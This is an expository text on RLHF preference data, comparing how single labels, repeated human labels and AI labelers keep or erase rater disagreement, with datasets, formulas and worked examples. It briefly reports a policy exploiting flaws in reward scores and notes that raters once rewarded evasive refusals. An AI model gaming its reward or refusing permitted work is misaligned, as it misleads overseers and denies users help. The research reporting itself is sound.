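Xiao and colleagues propose changing the objective so that the best policy reproduces the vote. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, and give the bonus the same weight as the reward:

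average of [ r(y) − log(policy probability of y) ]

The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If the rewards of two responses differ by ln(0.6/0.4), their probabilities are 60% and 40%. They prove that no other penalty of this general kind achieves an exact match, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the result.

In practice, the simplest version produced gibberish. Nearly all possible strings of text are meaningless, and a bonus for variety encourages the policy to produce them. The reward model doesn't prevent this because it has never learned to score such strings properly. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and lower values usually mean more natural writing. With OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, perplexity rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 under the standard method.

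The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to responses that the reference model considered reasonably likely, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. The mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Besides changing the balance of opinions, the method lengthened the Llama model's responses from an average of 108 tokens (words or parts of words) to 254.

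In the Llama comparison, the standard method used a β of 1, twenty times the value in Stiennon and colleagues' project. At that setting, training does not amplify the vote, and the mismatch comes from the reference model's own biases. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would undo the amplification from 1.5 to 3,300. The target was also the reward model's estimate of the vote, not an actual count. If the reward model's margins indicate disagreement as poorly as Zhang and colleagues found, a policy could match them closely and still misrepresent how people split.

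Slocum and colleagues offer a more gradual adjustment by splitting the KL penalty into two separately weighted parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy near the reference model. A developer can then raise the weight on variety without tying the policy more closely to the reference model. A weight of 1 on variety would stop the amplification of the majority altogether, but they got the best results from intermediate weights, because quality declined when the weight was too high. They suggest that some amplification may be useful when the minority labels are mistakes, because it works like a majority vote.

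Reproducing the vote can also satisfy fewer users than following the majority, even when the minority is not mistaken. If 60% of users want a detailed answer, the rest want a brief one, and the model cannot tell them apart, always giving a detailed answer satisfies 60% of them, while giving detailed answers 60% of the time and brief ones 40% of the time satisfies only 52%. Variety helps most when someone will see several responses, such as when a model makes repeated attempts at a hard problem and the less popular method is the one that works.

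## What is gained when several people judge the same comparison

A reward model trained on pooled single labels can learn that people often disagree, but it is poor at identifying which comparisons they disagree on. Asking several people to judge the same comparison measures their disagreement directly, but costs several times as much. Early developers nearly always bought new comparisons instead. Stiennon and colleagues did so even after finding that the majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' judgments more often than a single rater did. Later datasets with several raters per comparison can be used to estimate what developers lost by this choice.

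### What four later datasets keep

MultiPref, from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps the most detail about individual judgments. It contains 10,461 comparisons based on 5,323 prompts. Two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset records which of the 227 raters made each judgment, whether the preference was clear or slight, and how long the rater took. A developer can therefore count votes or follow one person across many comparisons. The dataset also includes a majority label, but anyone who trains only on that label discards the other information.

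NVIDIA collected about as many labels per comparison for HelpSteer2 but used them mainly to remove disagreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters judge each comparison on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), omitting zero to force a choice. They kept the three labels closest to one another and rounded their average to a whole number. They then dropped 10% of comparisons because those labels still differed by more than two points, and 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero.

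Together, these rules remove all visible disagreement over which response is better. On a scale without a zero, labels within two points of each other can favour different responses only if they are all −1 or 1. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average −⅓, which rounds to zero, so the comparison is dropped. The labels kept for each of the 7,118 remaining comparisons therefore all favour the same response, but the raters may have disagreed. If five people answered −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the rules would discard the first two labels and record a firm preference for the second response.

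Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878 after filtering. They took the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but discarding dissenting labels raises agreement whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) applied the same rules to a larger dataset, with labels from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues released the comparisons whose ratings averaged zero but didn't train on them. They left out the comparisons raters disagreed on most, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. NVIDIA's catalogue lists individual preferences from up to three raters per comparison, but three to five people judged each one, so the outlying labels are apparently missing.

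A team can collect several labels for each comparison without releasing how much they differ. NVIDIA originally excluded the most contested comparisons from its HelpSteer2 dataset. When Zhang and colleagues published the individual labels with NVIDIA's help, they included those comparisons, and the dataset grew from about 10,000 to 12,000.

In PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues, many participants talked to language models and scored the replies in their own conversations. The study did not plan for several people to score the same reply. Researchers can use the dataset to study how different people rate AI responses, but not how they would rate the same response.

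| Dataset | Size | Raters per item | What the release includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | Four | All four labels, with rater identities |
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 comparisons, later 12,000 | Three to five | Averages at first, individual labels later |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 comparisons | Three to five | Up to three labels each, without the most contested comparisons |
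| PRISM | Separate conversations | One | Each person's own scores |

### Training on the votes

Comparisons that raters disagree on can be useful for training. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used the overlap set from Stiennon and colleagues' project, where some comparisons had 22 votes. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

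The low-agreement set gave clearly the worst results on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the mixed set gave the best. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a reward model trained only on such cases learns superficial distinctions.

The training set also affected which qualities the reward models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. For factual consistency, the rank correlation was 0.75 after training on the high-agreement set and 0.35 after training on the mixed set. For relevance, meaning the choice of important content, it was 0.51 with the high-agreement set and 0.74 with the mixed set.

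These results are evidence against filters like NVIDIA's. They are weaker evidence for paying for repeated labels, because a random sample also includes both easy and contested comparisons, and drawing one doesn't require several votes per comparison.

Fang and colleagues tested what to do with the votes once a developer has them. They trained reward models on vote shares, on majority labels, and with the mean-and-variance method, which also used vote shares. Three of their datasets had human raters. The fourth, PersonalLLM, used ten reward models as raters. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response to each prompt counts as correct:

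| Dataset and model size | Vote shares | Majority labels | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% |

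No method was best in every case. Vote shares improved the reward model's confidence estimates more than its accuracy. In five of the six rows, they gave a lower cross-entropy than majority labels, which means that the model was less often confident and wrong. For the larger MultiPref model, cross-entropy was 0.58 with vote shares and 0.90 with majority labels.

Vote shares, which record disagreement between raters, also helped in policy training. Fang and colleagues trained a small language model against reward models based on MultiPref. With majority labels, the quality of its responses soon fell as the model exploited flaws in the reward scores. Quality held up better with vote shares, though a separate reward model, rather than people, judged the responses.

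The experiments probably understate what vote shares can do, because Fang and colleagues discarded every evenly split comparison and RewardBench has no questions where either answer is acceptable. The best version of their method beat all three alternatives in every row, but it relied on extra quality labels from other models.

In the *ResponseRank* experiments, Kaufmann and colleagues imitated ordinary data collection by picking one of MultiPref's four labels at random for each comparison. They used the full set of votes only to measure how strongly the raters agreed, then ranked the comparisons within small groups by agreement. Training pushed the reward model to give larger margins to higher-ranked comparisons. For example, if two comparisons have margins of 1.7 and 0.5, the formula gives a 77% chance that the first ranks above the second. Training raises that figure if raters agreed more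 about the first.

Having several votes on each comparison gave the reward model a basis for smaller margins where people disagreed, which ordinary reward models lack. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 52.6% to 55.6%, averaged over 30 runs. Sorting the comparisons at random instead lowered accuracy to 47.7%, so the gain came from the votes. The method matched the standard model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons.

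Kaufmann and colleagues also tried two kinds of soft label based on the same votes. Neither changed accuracy by more than half a point, and none of the differences were statistically significant.

Two things probably limit what is gained when four people judge the same comparison. Single labels already reflect the split in opinion on average, so adding three more only reduces chance variation. Four votes are also only a rough guide to what a population thinks. If the population is split 70/30, four raters will be unanimous 25% of the time and evenly split 26% of the time.

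### More comparisons or more labels

The *ResponseRank* method reached the same score as the standard method with 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four labels. It therefore used 2.8 times as many labels in total, which does not save money.

A fixed number of labels can cover every comparison once or a quarter of the comparisons four times. Kaufmann and colleagues did not test exactly a quarter, but they trained models on 20% and 30% of the comparisons. With agreement information, those models scored 38% and 41% on RewardBench 2, far below the 52.6% for a model trained on single labels for the full set. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, they scored 74.5% and 75.0%, slightly above the 74.2% for a model trained on single labels with two passes through the full set.

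The two tests gave different results because new comparisons helped much more on RewardBench 2 than on MultiPref. With two passes, going from a fifth of the data to all of it raised single-label accuracy on MultiPref by less than a point, while the standard model gained 15 points on RewardBench 2. New comparisons were therefore more useful than repeated labels for prompts unlike those in the training data, but repeated labels had a small advantage once further comparisons of the same kind helped little.

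Survey statisticians face a similar choice when they decide how many people to interview in each town. Suppose a developer wants the average vote share for one kind of comparison, such as detailed against brief answers, and collects k labels on each of n comparisons. The variance of the estimate is

D/n + W/(n·k)

where D is the variance in vote share from one comparison to the next, and W is the average variance between raters within a comparison. For a fixed number of labels, n·k doesn't change, so the second term doesn't either. The first term is smallest when n is as large as possible, which means one label per comparison.

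If vote shares average 70% across comparisons with a standard deviation of 20 points, the variance between comparisons (D) is 0.04 and the average variance between votes on the same comparison (W) is 0.17. With one label on each of 1,000 comparisons, the estimated average vote share has a typical error of 1.4 points. With five labels on each of 200 comparisons, the error is 1.9 points, and reducing it to 1.4 would take about 1,760 labels at five per comparison.

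The answer changes if the comparisons themselves are expensive. If producing one costs c and each label costs l, the best number of labels per comparison is

k = √( (c/l) · (W/D) )

or one, whichever is larger. With the same values for D and W, a comparison that costs as much as a label deserves two labels, and one that costs four times as much deserves four. At a tenth of the price of a label, one is enough. The early developers were close to this last case, because their prompts came from Reddit, customers or the raters themselves, and a model wrote the responses cheaply.

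This calculation is about averages, but sometimes a developer needs to know how people voted on a particular comparison. A test set needs dependable answers, and a model can't learn to ask a clarifying question when people disagree unless someone has found out where they disagree. Repeated labels are worth paying for in these cases, though a developer can limit them to a sample of comparisons. OpenAI's overlap sets were already such samples, so the early projects could have learned more about disagreement without collecting any more labels.

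### What repeated labels show about the causes

Much of the disagreement in these datasets concerns style. Among the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or excused, in 14% and 24%. A case could have more than one cause. People really do differ in their preferences about length and headings, but these are not differences in values.

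Even apparent differences of opinion may not last. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had the same two graduate students judge 720 comparisons from Anthropic's early dataset in two formats. In one, the students scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose between the two responses or marked no preference.

When choosing directly, two students gave the same answer 59% of the time, and a student's choice matched the one implied by their own scores 60% of the time. The gap was wider after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.40 between students and 0.50 between a student's choices and scores. Large disagreements also tended to occur on different comparisons in the two formats, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale where 1 would mean they occurred on the same ones.

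Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format. If the students had held stable but conflicting views, the same pairs of students should have kept disagreeing over the same comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in their instructions, which probably added to the instability because a student could interpret the word differently each time.

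*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also reports unstable answers from people who judged the same or similar material more than once. One PRISM participant scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

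Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This happened because inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so their answers did not simply cancel out. The less consistent half rated harm about 13 points lower on average than the other half.

The filtered verdicts may not be more accurate. Someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 will look both strict and consistent, since their answers have little room to vary, while someone who uses the whole scale will look less consistent even if they think more carefully about each case. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove a lenient view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The 18.6% applies to ratings of single prompts and may not carry over to choices between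 two responses.

Some dissenting raters have plainly misapplied the standard they were given. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports on people who used written definitions of harm to classify conversations. Some chose a single category when several applied. Others flagged death threats that had no identifiable target, without working through the definition. Better training would probably prevent some of these mistakes, and there is little reason to preserve them as a minority opinion.

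None of these studies gives a general figure for how much disagreement is noise. Estimating this would require both repeated labels and the kind of repeat test that Kreutzer and colleagues used, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters rarely judge the same response twice in the widely used preference datasets.

### Keeping disagreement for its own sake

Xu and colleagues argue that differences between raters reflect the plurality of human values and that preserving them is an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. On this view, the small gains from soft labels are irrelevant, and a dataset that turns a divided vote into a consensus misrepresents the people who produced it, even if the resulting reward model scores just as well.

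Xu and colleagues accept that some systems may take sides. They point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote but also publish the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer could train on the majority's choice as long as the minority's labels stayed on record. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this costs more and that it's still difficult to separate real disagreement from error.

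Coyne's distinction between raters' roles implies that the argument is strongest for raters who speak for a community and weaker for those who apply the researchers' preferences or a written definition.

Having several people judge each comparison is not always the best use of a labeling budget. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit raters as a survey would, with quotas for different groups, and for that purpose the range of people matters more than how many judge each comparison. MultiPref has exact vote counts but only 227 raters, while PRISM has more raters but no vote counts.

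## What an AI labeler supplies in place of many raters

An AI labeler can give a probability for each comparison, whereas a human rater usually just picked a winner. If the developer uses that probability as a soft label, a dataset labeled by a single model can appear to contain more disagreement than one labeled by 40 contractors. Whether it actually contains more disagreement depends on where the probability comes from.

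### How Constitutional AI produced its labels

Bai and colleagues began with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest by imitating examples. The assistant in training produced two responses to each prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a written principle and the two responses as options A and B. The question ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers recorded the model's probabilities of continuing with A and with B.

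Continuations other than A and B also have some probability, so the researchers rescaled the probabilities of A and B to add up to one. If A had a probability of 0.48 and B had 0.12, the label would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

For each comparison, the researchers drew one principle at random from a list of 16. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Anthropic's earlier data similarly had one crowdworker per comparison. The reward model never received the principle, so it averaged over principles as earlier reward models had averaged over raters. Suppose 12 of the principles lead to a label of 0.9 for a blunt refusal over a gentle one, and the other four lead to 0.2. Across many similar comparisons, the average label is 0.725.

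The AI labels covered only harmlessness. Crowdworkers still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, about 43% of the total. The researchers trained one reward model on both kinds of label, then ran reinforcement learning as before. AI feedback therefore left in place any effect that crowdworkers' disagreements about helpfulness had on training.

Bai and colleagues were also replacing a preference that many human raters shared. When labeling harmlessness, crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", partly because the instructions only asked which response was more harmless. The researchers wanted an assistant that explained its objections.

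### Soft labels, hard labels and limits

Training on soft labels gave much better results than training on hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the soft labels' probabilities were realistic. They judged the results by examining the trained models' responses and did not publish a measured difference.

They also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually ended by naming the better response, and the model then gave that answer a probability close to 100%. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more, so the researchers used the narrower range for their main results with written reasoning.

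The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why this worked. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a reward margin of 4.6 between the two responses, while a label of 0.6 corresponds to only 0.41. In the formula for the best policy, making the margin 11 times smaller has the same effect on those responses as making the KL penalty 11 times larger, so the limit restrained the policy.

Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent also removed most of the information in them. If nearly all of them start out close to 0 or 1, nearly all of the limited labels are 60/40, for obvious cases and close calls alike. Someone who saw the dataset might conclude that the public was deeply divided on every question, when the researchers had chosen the limit because training worked better with it.

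Bai and colleagues had the impression that using many principles made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single one. In an earlier stage, where the assistant criticised and rewrote its own answers, the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. They describe many of the 16 principles as quite similar and say they chose them in an ad hoc way. The principles varied the question put to the model, but one team wrote them all and one model interpreted them, so a person whose idea of harm was not on the list had no influence on the labels.

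### Confidence is not a vote share

A labeler is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues wrote a set of comparisons and found that their feedback model was reasonably well calibrated when checked against their own answers. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) instead scores how well a model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would give a particular label, and scores this separately from how well the model predicts the majority's label.

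A labeler can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose it judges 100 pairs of answers that differ in tone, where people split 70/30 on every pair, and 100 pairs that differ in an obscure fact, which every rater looks up and gets right.

| Type of pair | How people vote | Labeler's probability for its choice | How often its choice matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 70/30 | 95% | 95% |
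| Obscure fact | 100/0 | 60% | 60% |

The labeler is perfectly calibrated about the majority's choice in both rows, but its soft labels imply near-unanimity where people are divided and doubt where they all agree. For tone, a label of 0.95 calls for a margin of 2.9, while the vote would justify a margin of only 0.85. On average, the labels give 22.5% of the probability to the less likely answer, more than the average human minority of 15%. A developer who checked only the average would miss that the doubt was on the wrong comparisons.

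It would be better to test the probabilities against the answers of randomly chosen raters than against an answer key. Among all the comparisons labeled 70%, about 70% of those raters would then have to agree with the labeler. This would still only constrain the average, so raters could agree unanimously with the labeler on half of those comparisons and split 40/60 against it on the other half.

The 2025 paper therefore measures how well a model predicts disagreement in two ways. The first is whether the model's uncertainty rises and falls with people's, and the second is how close its predicted share of raters choosing each label is to the real share. If people split 80/20, 70/30 and 60/40 on three items and a model predicts 95/5, 90/10 and 85/15, it scores almost perfectly on the first measure but greatly underestimates the disagreement. The paper also notes that language models, especially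 those trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, are optimised to predict majority labels.

A model's confidence carries some information about human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are, on a scale from 0 when all options are equally likely to 1 when the model is certain. In BABE, a dataset of news sentences labeled for bias, people agreed more often on the items where Luna and Sonnet 5 were more certain. For a third model, Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker, and agreement didn't rise steadily with certainty. The results also varied between datasets. A developer would need to check a new labeler's probabilities against repeated human labels before assuming that they follow human disagreement.

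### Asking one model more than once

A developer can also get a range of answers by asking the same model again under different conditions. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), the conference version of the 2023 *RLAIF* paper, Lee, Phatale and colleagues did this to deal with position bias. They used Google's PaLM 2 models as labelers and took soft labels from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2".

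The order of the responses affected which one the AI labeler preferred. When the researchers swapped the two, the largest model favoured the same position both times in 18% of cases, almost always the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of cases, almost always the second. A labeler choosing at random would have done so in 50% of cases.

They therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a response gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. A reward model trains on this label exactly as it would on a 60/40 vote, but the 0.6 comes from one model's sensitivity to the order of the responses. Such reversals may be more common when the responses are close in quality. If so, the averaged label would be a rough sign of a close call, but not of two groups of people wanting different things.

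Lee and colleagues also varied the labeler's reasoning by sampling 16 written rationales for each pair, with different amounts of randomness, and averaging the resulting probabilities. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% for a single rationale without randomness to 76.2% at the lowest randomness setting and 72.8% at the highest. If the rationales had been like separate raters, averaging should have raised agreement, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues combined the votes of three raters. Using four rationales instead of 16 made almost no difference. Lee and colleagues suspect that randomness produced worse reasoning.

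In another experiment they did without the reward model. During policy training, the labeler assigned a probability to each score from 1 to 10 for every new response, and the reward was the average score weighted by those probabilities. A response with an equal chance of a 2 and a 10 would earn the same 6 as one that was certain to get a 6, so the reward did not reflect the spread in the labeler's judgment.

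### A simulated crowd

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to imitate the variability of human raters. They wanted researchers to have a cheap simulator for testing training methods before paying for human labels. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt matched human labels about as often as people agreed with one another, but they were far too consistent to reproduce what happens when a developer trains on human labels.

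They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated raters. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format, the examples they included and how many comparisons they covered at once. Two GPT-4 raters also had instructions to prefer long or short answers. For training, they also reversed 25% of the labels at random.

Variability here is how often one label differed from the majority of three others for the same comparison. The table converts each figure into the vote split that would produce it if every comparison were equally contested. The last column shows how often crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to Davinci003's. Before preference training, they preferred the chatbot's answers 44% of the time.

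| Source of labels | Variability | Equivalent vote | Chatbot's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 73/27 | 55% |
| 13 simulated raters | 0.26 | 80/20 | Not reported |
| 13 simulated raters, 25% of labels reversed | 0.43 | 66/34 | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 92/8 | 50% |

The single GPT-4 prompt ran without random sampling, so even its 0.10 probably came from changes in the order and grouping of the responses. Within the pool, most of the variability came from differences between the underlying models. Raters built on the same model tended to agree even when their prompts differed, so changing the prompt added less variability than changing the model.

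The random reversals brought the total past the human figure, but they affected every comparison in the same way. If a share p of the pool prefers A, reversing a quarter of the labels changes that share to

0.25 + 0.5p

A unanimous vote becomes 75/25, an 80/20 vote becomes 65/35, and an even split stays even. The majority never changes, which is why Dubois and colleagues call this noise unbiased. But each vote moves halfway towards an even split, however much people disagree about that comparison. The simulator could therefore match people's average disagreement without containing information about which comparisons they disagree on.

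The simulator reproduced the decline in quality that Stiennon and colleagues saw when they optimised a policy too far, but only when it included the reversed labels. A single GPT-4 prompt with reversed labels produced the decline, while the 13 raters without them did not. Random errors can therefore explain the decline, but this doesn't establish that people's disagreements are random errors.

Training on the simulated crowd's labels, including the reversed ones, did not improve the chatbot, and the more consistent GPT-4 labels worked better. Dubois and colleagues recommend a single consistent labeler for training a chatbot that will be deployed. Human labels produced the best chatbot, even though they varied much more than GPT-4's. This could mean that the variation in human labels is useful, but the crowdworkers who judged the chatbots apparently came from the same group that supplied the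 training labels, so the comparison favoured the chatbot trained on that group's preferences.

The project also used AI to reduce disagreement. The researchers had already selected 16 of 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 70% of the time. They then compared each crowdworker with GPT-4, dismissed one who agreed with it only about half the time, and deleted that person's labels. ChatGPT often did not pick a winner and gave replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". To get a usable label, the researchers lowered the probability of words like "neither" and "both", which suppressed the replies that came closest, among all these labelers' responses, to indicating that people might disagree.

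### Panels of different models

If most of the variety among AI labelers comes from the underlying model, a panel of models from different companies should come closer to a group of people. Two studies from 2026 tested how much each additional model contributes. Both use a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

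Here n is the number of judges on the panel and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test already had labels from 100 people, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used comparisons between responses, mainly from the benchmark RewardBench, and an error meant picking the response the benchmark counts as worse.

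| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. On this and two related datasets, the model panels were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Kohli gives figures of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators on the same datasets, so people departed from the majority in more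 varied ways.

The three frontier models come from different companies and were each right about 92% of the time on RewardBench, but they tended to be wrong on the same examples. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models. On RewardBench, judges with different prompt styles also shared errors just as often as judges with the same style.

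Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models, at only 0.07 on RewardBench. Adding five open-weight models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges. But much of the variety they added consisted of mistakes, since the open-weight models were right only about two-thirds of the time. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three frontier models from different companies (93.3%).

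These studies measure whether additional judges help to find the right answer. A panel meant to represent people should also split on the comparisons where people split, and in similar proportions. Independence doesn't make a panel representative, since coin flips are perfectly independent but represent nobody, and real people with a common culture make correlated judgments. A low effective number is still a problem, because models that nearly always vote together can't reproduce a 70/30 split. A high one isn't enough, because the models may disagree on different questions than people do, such as arithmetic rather than manners.

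All the variation described so far comes from AI models rather than from different people. Using different principles changes the question a model is asked, reordering the responses or sampling randomly can change one model's answer, and using a panel changes which model answers. Any of these kinds of variation might happen to resemble human disagreement, but a developer can only find out by comparing the labels with people's votes.

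### What AI-labeled datasets keep

Constitutional AI and RLAIF both used the labeler's probabilities in training, but later public datasets often leave them out. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five widely used open preference datasets, some with human labels and some with AI labels. Only a few included explicit human scores, and others listed just a winner and a loser, without showing how much better the winner was. Companies with the most advanced models mostly don't disclose their preference data, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies keep the probabilities.

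Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, which scored the listed winner higher in only 70–80% of cases in four of the datasets. They then combined the five datasets into a new one, using the reward model's scores as one of several filters. Pairs on which two automated judges differed were candidates for removal, the same way NVIDIA treated disagreement between people. The resulting dataset was smaller but trained better models than any of the originals.

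*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of how developers use a panel. Four language models assessed 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, determined the training data. It classified each answer by whether it was correct, complete and supported by the provided documents, and a fixed rule turned those classifications into winners and losers. Of 3,600 possible pairs, the researchers dropped the ties and kept 1,220.

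The other three judges served as a check. Rebuilding the pairs from their classifications gave the same winner 91.7% of the time and the opposite winner 1.2% of the time. Most of the rest presumably became ties. OpenAI had used its overlap sets in much the same way. This kind of check makes sense for legal accuracy, because a judge who disagrees about what a statute says is probably wrong.

Other developers use a panel of AI judges only to decide which comparisons to keep. Hossain and colleagues say a common strategy is to keep an example only when enough judges agree on it. This filter discards the comparisons on which the models split, and those that remain have less support than they appear to. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 all choose the same response, their agreement counts as only about 1.4 independent opinions.

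## How much spread the switch to AI labels removes

How much spread an AI labeler removes depends on what it replaces. In the projects that set the pattern for preference training, one person usually judged each comparison. Ideally, many people would judge each comparison, and the developer would keep every vote and the name of the person who cast it, but no large chatbot project worked that way when AI labelers arrived. Training can therefore only have lost the spread that single human labels already gave it. Any further spread that the ideal pipeline would have recorded was a missed opportunity rather than a loss.

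### Losses against two baselines

| What the labels contain | One human label per comparison | Many human labels per comparison | One AI labeler | Loss against one human label | Loss against many human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share within a comparison | No | Yes | An estimate at best, and only with soft labels | None | The error in the estimate, or everything with hard labels |
| Variation across comparisons from changing raters | Yes | Yes | No, but soft labels can have the same effect on training | Whatever the soft labels fail to reproduce | The same |
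| Rater identity | Some developers knew it but left it out of training | Yes | There is no rater to identify | Nothing that training used | The means to tell groups of people apart |

An AI labeler may even predict people's votes on a single comparison better than one person does. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people are split, the true vote share predicts their votes better than any hard label, whether the label came from a person or a model. Single human labels have an advantage only when a reward model pools them across many comparisons, because each may come from a different person.

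### A comparison that splits people 70/30

Take again the 1,000 comparisons in which 70% of people prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. Randomly assigned single raters give a reward margin of about 0.85. Now suppose that one AI labeler judges all 1,000 and gives the detailed answer the same label every time:

| AI label for the detailed answer | Reward margin | Implied chance that two raters disagree |
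|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 18% |
| Hard label | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

A soft label of 0.7 keeps all of the disagreement on this measure, even though one model supplied every label. A label of 0.9 removes more than half of it. With a consistent hard label, the margin keeps growing as long as training continues.

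Ten AI labelers that all assign a probability of 0.9 lead to the same margin as one, so adding labelers doesn't by itself change the result. How much spread is lost depends on how closely the labels match the human vote and whether the developer keeps the probabilities. A developer who needs hard labels could also draw each winner at random using the labeler's probability. A labeler that assigns the detailed answer a probability of 0.7 would then choose it about 700 times in 1,000, as people do.

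With the usual KL penalty, the best policy gives the detailed answer nearly every time whether the margin is 0.85 or 2.20. The difference matters when detail competes with another quality. Suppose accuracy adds 1.5 points to a response's score and detail adds the margin. An accurate brief answer then scores 0.65 higher than an inaccurate detailed one if the margin is 0.85, but 0.70 lower if it is 2.20. Because the AI labels overstate how much people agree about detail, they would train the model to favor detail over accuracy in this case.

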